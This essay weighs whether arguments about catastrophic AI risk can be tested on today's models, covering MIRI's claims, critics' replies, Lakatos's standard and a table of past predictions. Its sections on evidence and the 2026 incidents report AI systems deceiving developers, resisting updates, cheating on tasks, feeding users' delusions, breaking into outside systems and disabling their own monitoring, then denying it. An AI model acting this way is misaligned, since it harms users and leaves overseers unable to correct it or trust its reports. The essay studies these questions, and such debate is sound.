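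Zack Davis (2023) turned the dispute into a fictional debate, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*. One reader thought Davis's dialogues refined the questions much better than the original discussion did. The optimist, Simplicia, shows GPT-4 agreeing to let people correct it. The pessimist, Doomimir, says that this is role-play, and that GPT-4 would pretend to be a cat or a rock just as readily. Simplicia answers that if an AI simulates a helpful assistant well enough to do the work, it is in practice doing what an assistant does. For example, engineers have used a language model to turn "I spilled something" into steps for a robot, which finds a sponge and brings it over.

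They also argue about a fault in which language models repeat the same phrase endlessly. Doomimir takes it as a sign that good behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar situations. Simplicia points out that the model's competence breaks down too, so it is useless rather than dangerous. The fault is therefore not an example of the sharp left turn, in which competence carries over to new situations but good behaviour doesn't. However, it doesn't show that stronger models would fail as harmlessly.

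### Who was right?

The MIRI researchers were right that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Soares made this clear in his value-learning paper, years before GPT-4. But Barnett had said the same at the top of his post. They refuted a claim he hadn't made and largely failed to answer his actual claim, that MIRI had also thought it hard to specify values in a usable form.

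Bensinger addressed it after Barnett explained himself again. He said he didn't think MIRI had ever treated a function that matches ordinary people's judgement as an important part of the problem. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's 2016 research agenda, which named specifying the right objective as one of two major obstacles. He could reply that MIRI meant an objective that would stay safe under extreme optimisation, which GPT-4 hasn't provided. That would be a reasonable defence, but he would be accepting that specification was an important problem and disputing only how much of it GPT-4 has solved.

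MIRI's emphasis did shift, at least in how it presented its case. Soares explained that he had usually started with the fragility of human values because it was the easiest first step for most audiences, and left the harder steps for later. This plausibly explains why the broom and cancer-cure examples were so prominent, without requiring that anyone changed their mind. It also means that people who learned the argument from those examples could reasonably think GPT-4 had weakened it.

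How much GPT-4 shows about the difficulty of alignment is a separate question. Mowshowitz, who sided mostly with MIRI, conceded that GPT-4's common sense must count as some good news, because people would have taken a lack of it as a bad sign. This follows Yudkowsky's own rule of conservation of expected evidence, though the amount of evidence can be small. A reader who agreed with Barnett compared his point with the 43 items in *AGI Ruin* and found that it dealt with only part of one. The items overlap and some matter more than others, so the count doesn't measure the remaining danger, but it shows how someone can accept Barnett's argument and remain a pessimist.

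How much GPT-4 should change anyone's mind depends mostly on whether its good behaviour is evidence of what it cares about, and the replies didn't settle this. Yudkowsky said in 2024 that people who infer from language models that alignment is easy are mistaken, but that explaining why would take a separate post. Other commenters pointed out that these models mostly do what users want as well as knowing what it is, despite odd lapses such as writing a rhyming poem for someone who asked for one that didn't rhyme. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own, and what evidence would tell the two apart. A sceptic replied that an AI would probably have to be at least roughly as capable as a human, including at acting on its own, before it made sense to say that it had values. By that standard, neither good nor bad conduct by a model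 of GPT-4's strength is evidence about whether developers can instil good values.

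## Can the arguments be tested on models below the threshold?

A theory about strong AI can also have implications for weak AI, which people can test. If the conduct of a model like GPT-4 is no evidence about the values of stronger models, people could test the catastrophic-risk argument only by building an AI that might kill them. Proponents can gain credibility by predicting results on weak models in advance, and they lose it if they only explain results afterwards.

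### Lakatos's test

An ad hoc revision is a change to a theory that saves it from contrary evidence but yields no new testable prediction. The philosopher Imre Lakatos built a way of judging science around this idea in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). Scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one bad result, and Lakatos thought they were often right not to. They keep its central claims and change the assumptions around them. He therefore judged a series of versions of a theory, which he called a research programme. A programme progresses if its changes predict new facts and observers confirm some of them, and it degenerates if its supporters only explain facts already known.

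In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where it must be. In September 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury, proposing a planet near the Sun that became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it. Both proposals protected Newton's theory and gave astronomers a place to look. Vulcan would have become an ad hoc revision if its supporters had answered each failed search by claiming that the planet was smaller or darker than they had thought.

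By this standard, someone may raise the danger threshold after a safe release if they also make a new prediction about the next models, such as which faults will appear in them and under what conditions. It is not enough to say only that the threshold lies above the model just released.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a research programme, since one can degenerate for years and then recover. The test also measures how well people have argued, and a badly argued conclusion can still be true.

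### A theory about superintelligence alone

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in November 2025 as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this dispute. They ask for a theory with some support from existing AI systems, and they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about those systems. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence.

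They also think the evidence so far points the other way. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, often giving it new tools, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of evidence in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They say a model's friendly talk reveals little about what is going on inside it, because its developers trained it until it talked that way.

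Barnett and colleagues reply that people could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe there is a plot without specific evidence of one.

The cookie comparison works against someone who claims to know that today's models are hiding murderous plans, but less well against the book's actual claim, which is about what models would do with much more power. A LessWrong user who signs as S.K. went through the essay line by line and pointed out that no existing model could take over or survive without people. Unlike an office poisoner, who could act at any time, a model that wanted to take over would therefore gain nothing by trying now, so both sides should expect to see no plots.

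Barnett and colleagues' complaint about timing bears most directly on Lakatos's test. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that models with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly. Yet when such evidence arrived, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theories had always been compatible with it. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the two reinterpreted old claims or the claims were always vague, but say that either way the theory only explains things after the fact.

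A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay rejected the demand for data, arguing that the case for AI risk has to be largely logical. On this view, some dangerous behaviours won't appear until models are very capable, or will be trivially easy to counter until then. When researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

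This is a fair defence of reasoning ahead of the data. But the book's main premise, that training produces goals quite unlike the intended ones, is a claim about how training works, and researchers can study that now.

The two sides already disagree about this premise, and experiments could address the disagreement. The book compares training to evolution, which shaped humans to have children, yet humans invented contraceptives. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every weight in the network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. If everyone around a child thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest, the child will very probably think so too.

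Another commenter on the forum replied that developers have much less control than it sounds, because they reach all those weights only through a simple scoring rule and a standard procedure for updating them. People can test models far below the danger threshold to measure how closely a model's behavior follows what its developers rewarded, and how well that holds in unfamiliar situations.

Another defence is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Nobody can say which moves a strong chess engine will make against a beginner, but we can predict that it will win because people have watched many such games. Usually, though, someone who can predict the end can also predict some of the steps. An astronomer who forecasts an asteroid impact, for example, can say where the asteroid will be next month. And if recent models' behaviour has made a proponent more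 confident, then by conservation of expected evidence some other behaviour would have made them less confident, and they should be able to describe that behaviour.

### Would there be time to correct mistakes?

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the claim that developers must do all their testing before the danger threshold. They say that people made cars, planes and electricity safer by building successive versions and fixing what went wrong, and that the same approach can work for AI because its capability is a continuum. They give Microsoft as an example of something in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off like a tool, but it couldn't easily take over the world either.

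They expect AIs to spend time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people watch for problems and correct them. They would expect the same if people used genetic engineering to make each generation of humans more intelligent. They say this process of correction has already worked with language models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw the problems and patched them.

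Proponents reply that even if capability rises gradually, some system will be the first one people can't correct. Suppose capability rises in a hundred small steps and an AI could defeat all opposition from step 61 onwards. The AI at step 61 is hardly more capable than the one at step 60. If an AI's conduct depends mainly on its abilities and training, what developers learned at step 60 should still mostly apply. But if its conduct depends on whether it can get away with something, it could change sharply at step 61, when the opportunity appears. The book's supplement illustrates this with dragons that grow up slowly, then nod to each other and burn their masters once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

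The Microsoft example doesn't settle this either, because Microsoft obeys most laws partly out of its staff's ordinary scruples and partly because courts could punish it, and nobody has seen how it would behave if no court could. The example is still a reply to the view that AIs will go straight from helpless to unstoppable. In a long middle period, developers would have many chances to find out whether an AI still behaves well when it gains a little more freedom.

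S.K. uses the scenario *AI 2027* to show how correction might fail. A company improves its AI through several versions, but nobody notices that Agent-3 has become misaligned, because people can't read its reasoning. The problem comes to light only after its successor, Agent-4, has turned against the company, and *AI 2027* presents even that discovery as uncertain. Because the scenario is fictional, it can't show that such a failure is likely, but it does suggest monitoring whether developers can still follow how their models reach decisions.

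Proponents and their critics had identified this disagreement before ChatGPT. In a 2021 exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares suggested that the dispute depended partly on whether there would be a fairly long period when AI wasn't yet frightening and people could study it and learn to align it. Later that year, in a logged conversation with Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah said he expected AI to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. METR's figures for the length of tasks that models can complete rise from seconds with GPT-2 to hours with GPT-5, which fits Shah's expectation better. But task length can grow smoothly even if the way models do the tasks changes suddenly.

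### Six kinds of evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from current models. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one whose stranger drives happen to produce helpful behaviour in normal conditions. Both AIs would behave well most of the time, so Yudkowsky and Soares say people should look at unusual cases, and they list six kinds.

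| Evidence | What happened | A human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | An early version lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware | Fraud |
| Self-preservation test | In a scenario invented by Anthropic, nine out of ten models showed, or acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update | Killing to save oneself |
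| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It cheated on hard coding tasks, and one user said it apologised and then cheated in less visible places | Cheating in an exam |
| Grok | xAI's chatbot made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Nazism |
| ChatGPT | It flattered users excessively after an update | Flattery |
| Several chatbots | They fed users' delusions, with some cases of psychosis and suicide | Leading a cult |

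Yudkowsky and Soares say that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour in every case is distinctly human. They spell out only the parallel with Hitler, but the others are easy to fill in. They add that such behaviour is rare, as it is among people, and that since Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, they should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

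Other examples are stranger than these six. S.K. mentions a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. The supplement adds that conversations between several models can turn into gibberish, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them.

Even in the Grok case, where the chatbot took on a human character, it switched to that character more easily than a person would. S.K. quotes the instruction that reportedly caused the switch, which told the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Very few people would respond to that by calling themselves Hitler. Another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, makes the general point that the important thing is the machinery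 that determines which mask a model wears.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions the premise that AIs will be alien. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn human concepts such as honesty and harm very early, and it plausibly represents many things much as people do.

The argument over the word "alien" may matter less than the space both sides give it suggests. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because other people wouldn't share all of their preferences. S.K. says that if AIs do have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as it would have been to stop the Germans supporting the Nazis. So Barnett and colleagues' answer weakens the claim that AIs are strange more than the claim that they could be dangerous. Their answer still matters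 for how bad the outcome would be, because an AI with broadly human motives would probably care about people at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI which acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice.

The cases of delusion are the most useful of the six for this dispute because they bear on the difference between understanding and caring. When asked, ChatGPT says it is wrong to encourage a psychotic person's beliefs, but in long conversations it sometimes does so anyway. This is a real example of a model knowing what is good and not acting on it. But the supplement also gives another possible explanation, which is that the model in some sense loses track of what it knows after several hours of conversation. That would be a failure of competence, and better models might not have it.

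The larger difficulty is that the theory allows for good behaviour in ordinary cases and bad behaviour in unusual ones, which is roughly what anyone would expect of a new technology with faults. The theory would be at risk if a generation of models behaved well even in the unusual cases, however hard people looked for exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares partly rule out this test in advance by saying that "nice surface behavior" is all that modern methods can really train for. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as giving a decent chance that companies will deal with AI-induced psychosis with patches that push the weirdness further from view. If good behaviour would only mean that the weirdness was better hidden, it could not count as evidence against the theory.

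They could avoid this by saying beforehand what result would impress them. The supplement contains one candidate. It reports that skilled users often get a new model to break its rules within hours of its release, and that no company has prevented this. If the same users tried for a year and failed, that should count as some evidence.

### What did proponents predict, and when?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the clearest advance prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that an advanced AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, keep its goal from being changed and gather resources, because these help it achieve the goal. He wrote that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines unless its designers took special care.

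Others extended this to deception. In 2014 Bostrom described an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues argued that an AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to deceive or manipulate programmers who wanted to correct it. Conduct of this kind appeared in 2025, in the early version of Claude Opus 4 and in the self-preservation test.

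By Lakatos's standard, these were new facts, and observers confirmed some of them a decade or more later. There are two reasons to discount this success. First, writers and film-makers had the idea earlier. Robots revolted in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* killed astronauts who planned to disconnect it. Second, language models learn from text that contains those stories and Omohundro's argument, so a model in a staged test may be imitating what people said an AI would do. Omohundro expected an AI to protect itself because doing so serves its goal. To confirm that reason as well as the behaviour, researchers would have to show that a model protects itself more when doing so helps with its task.

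Proponents deserve less credit for foreseeing that AIs would exploit badly designed rewards, because the problem was already known. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum traced it to a 1998 paper, published two years before MIRI was founded. The researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track learned to collect rewards by driving along a straight stretch and reversing back over it. It was still useful to warn later that more capable systems would have the same problem.

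#### Ngo's request

Yudkowsky's expectations about AI rested partly on expected utility theory, which describes an agent as weighing outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with the theory, because it is very easy to overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data one already has.

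Yudkowsky answered that the theory's deep predictions tend to be ones people had already made from common sense, such as that people want some things more than others. Evolutionary psychology has the same problem, because when it predicts that humans will enjoy sex, a sceptic can always say that everybody knew that. Yudkowsky called these "Not advance predictions, but predictions nonetheless". He also said there were only two major examples of general intelligence to reason from, natural selection and humans.

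Ngo replied that a theory based on so few examples needed successful predictions even more. Yudkowsky said he would have loved a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but compared the situation to being lost in a forest. A person without a map should still work out which way is probably north and walk that way, with less confidence than someone who has a map. This is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but it is harder to reconcile with the near-certainty of the book's title.

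Two of Yudkowsky's answers can be tested on AI. He said that a large neural network trained until it could solve many new problems would by default weigh outcomes and divide limited resources between competing plans. He also said that people who want money will look for a way around a regulation that blocks one way of making it. This second claim applies just as well to AI agents.

#### The olympiad bet

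In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano agreed on a public test, which was whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. In July 2025, both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the standard for gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the contest's organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model without entering. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

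This was a genuine prediction, made almost four years in advance against a well-informed opponent, but it is only weak evidence. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano did, which would raise his credibility relative to Christiano's by a factor of two. Christiano thought it would be reasonable to adjust by less because neither of them had studied the question carefully. Christiano had also given 4% to a harder result, an AI solving the hardest problem, which the systems that reached gold in 2025 failed to solve. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* adds that earlier models were already close to this level, so the medals were not much of a surprise by the time they came.

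The bet was mainly about how soon AI would be good at mathematics, and a win for Yudkowsky would not be evidence of what an AI would want. Christiano said that such a win would raise his own estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very fast take-off from 30% to 50%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a bold prediction too, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky did name some events that would be evidence for Christiano's view over his own, including the world economy doubling within four years while people are still around to see it.

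#### What they missed

Proponents were most wrong about language models. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had changed his mind a lot because of the deep learning revolution. He had argued for years that AI could advance quickly by improving itself, and had missed the duller possibility that developers could get powerful AI by using far more computing hardware. He called his self-improvement argument correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the argument was simply incorrect, because it relied on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make it irrelevant. Yudkowsky accepted that he should have stated the assumption.

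In another part of the same series, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3. Yudkowsky said that someone he called Dario, presumably Dario Amodei, who helped lead OpenAI's work on the model, had made something like an advance prediction of it, but he didn't claim to have done so himself. He also doubted that developers could reach human-level performance simply by enlarging the GPT design to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and training it on 10¹³ samples. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he allowed that systems like GPT might hit a limit before they could learn as deeply as humans do. Developers have since added long stages of reinforcement learning, so today's models don't quite test that doubt, but scaling up GPT-like systems has produced a good deal more progress than he seemed to expect.

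Yudkowsky and Soares also did not say beforehand that capable models would be broadly cooperative. Bensinger has conceded that MIRI changed some of its models of AI because language skills arrived early.

| Prediction | Who and when | Result | Before or after the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs exploit faulty rewards | Researchers had seen it by 1998 | Common in later models | After |
| AIs protect themselves and gather resources | Omohundro, 2008 | Self-protection in staged tests, 2025 | Before |
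| AIs deceive people to avoid correction | Bostrom, 2014; Soares and colleagues, 2015 | Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Before |
| Larger networks bring broad abilities | Yudkowsky credits "Dario" | GPT-3, 2020 | After, for Yudkowsky |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (at least 16%) | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Gold, July 2025 | Before |
| Capable language models cooperate with users | No forecast by Yudkowsky or Soares | GPT-4, 2023 | After |
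| Odd behaviour reveals alien drives | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | The six cases had already happened | After |

A short list like this depends heavily on who chooses the entries. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts, was originally meant to say that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief had guided each stage of his career. Its author dropped the claim after realising that the examples were only the ones that had come to mind.

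Even so, it is fairly clear that proponents were good at predicting what a goal-directed AI might do and bad at predicting what kind of AI people would build. Their successful predictions rebut the charge that the theory has no implications for weaker systems. But they don't support the much stronger claim that an AI trained by current methods would almost certainly want things incompatible with human survival, because the same predictions would follow from a theory on which misaligned goals were merely possible.

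### Break-ins and cheating in 2026

Most of the evidence from 2025 came from staged tests. In 2026, AI agents misbehaved in the real world, which makes it harder to dismiss their behavior as role-playing.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the conduct misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

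OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Later that month the company described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

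These incidents look a lot like what Omohundro and Yudkowsky described. The agents had a task, met an obstacle and went around it, and in OpenAI's two cases the obstacle was human monitoring. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most plausible future risks had precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and exploiting rewards. Weakened monitoring is a more serious fault than either, and it directly affects whether people can correct an AI.

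But the details fit the critics' view in some ways. In Anthropic's tests, people had asked the models to break into computers, and the mistake was about which computers were real. None of the agents is known to have sought power for a purpose of its own. People also found the faults, published them and could work on them, as Barnett and colleagues expected of the middle period. But the discovery was sometimes slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, and *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government learned of it only in September.

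If these are ordinary faults, developers should be able to reduce them, and there is some evidence that they can. The security company Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. So present training methods don't fix the rate of cheating, and two of the most capable models available are among those that cheat least. S.K. had noticed something similar with flattery and delusions in 2025. Kimi K2 did best on two measures of these, and its developers had relied on checkable tasks and self-criticism in its training rather than on pleasing users.

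A model with a low cheating rate can still be unsafe. At a rate of 0.8%, 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's would produce about eight cases of cheating. Gray Swan can count only the cheating it detects, so a model that had learned to cheat without being noticed would get a good score.

Proponents can correctly point out that Bostrom's scenario also predicts falling rates until the AI turns on people. But if a low rate is only what one would expect before the turn, a high rate in some other model can't matter much either. A proponent who cites the 62.8% figure as support has to accept the 0.8% figure as evidence against, even if both are weak.

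Testing whether repairs carry over to new situations could distinguish the two views. Suppose a developer trains a model not to tamper with its monitoring, and outsiders then test it in situations the developer never thought of. If the fault is mostly gone there too, that supports the critics' view that faults are steadily corrected. If it keeps coming back in new forms, or if more capable models misbehave less when they know people are watching and more when they don't, proponents will have confirmed something that no one would expect from ordinary faults. The incidents of 2026 don't settle this, but they show that people can run such tests on models that are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

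### When prophecy fails

Some critics compare proponents to religious groups that predict the end of the world. Barnett and colleagues say the book's methods are closer to theology than to science, though they add that dismissing its authors simply as religious leaders would be unfair.

People who argue that believers cling harder to failed predictions usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They observed a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. According to the book, when neither arrived, the committed members believed more strongly and began to seek converts. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which Thomas Kelly based on newly opened archives, casts serious doubt on that account. Kelly found that the group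 had sought converts well before the date and fell apart soon after it. One of the researchers had also posed as a spiritual authority and influenced events. The study is therefore poor evidence that people cling harder to failed predictions, including those about AI.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, by Ben Landau-Taylor (2026), makes a better comparison, with earlier fears that technology would destroy civilisation. Politicians in the 1930s expected bombing to do it, and later generations expected nuclear fallout, overpopulation or the exhaustion of raw materials. Landau-Taylor says that people give such a disaster 20 or 30 years to arrive and then lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the argument. The most careful thinkers speak only of possible scenarios, so events never prove them wrong. This is a reason to want more than a vivid story, but Landau-Taylor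 accepts that each prediction should be judged on its merits. Some of the earlier dangers shrank because people acted on the warnings. Governments made industry filter its waste, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

The comparison with Martin fails because she named a day and the day passed. Yudkowsky refuses to give dates, and his claim depends on somebody building a superintelligence, which nobody has done. His claim therefore can't fail the way hers did, so critics have to look for mistakes in what he said about weaker machines.
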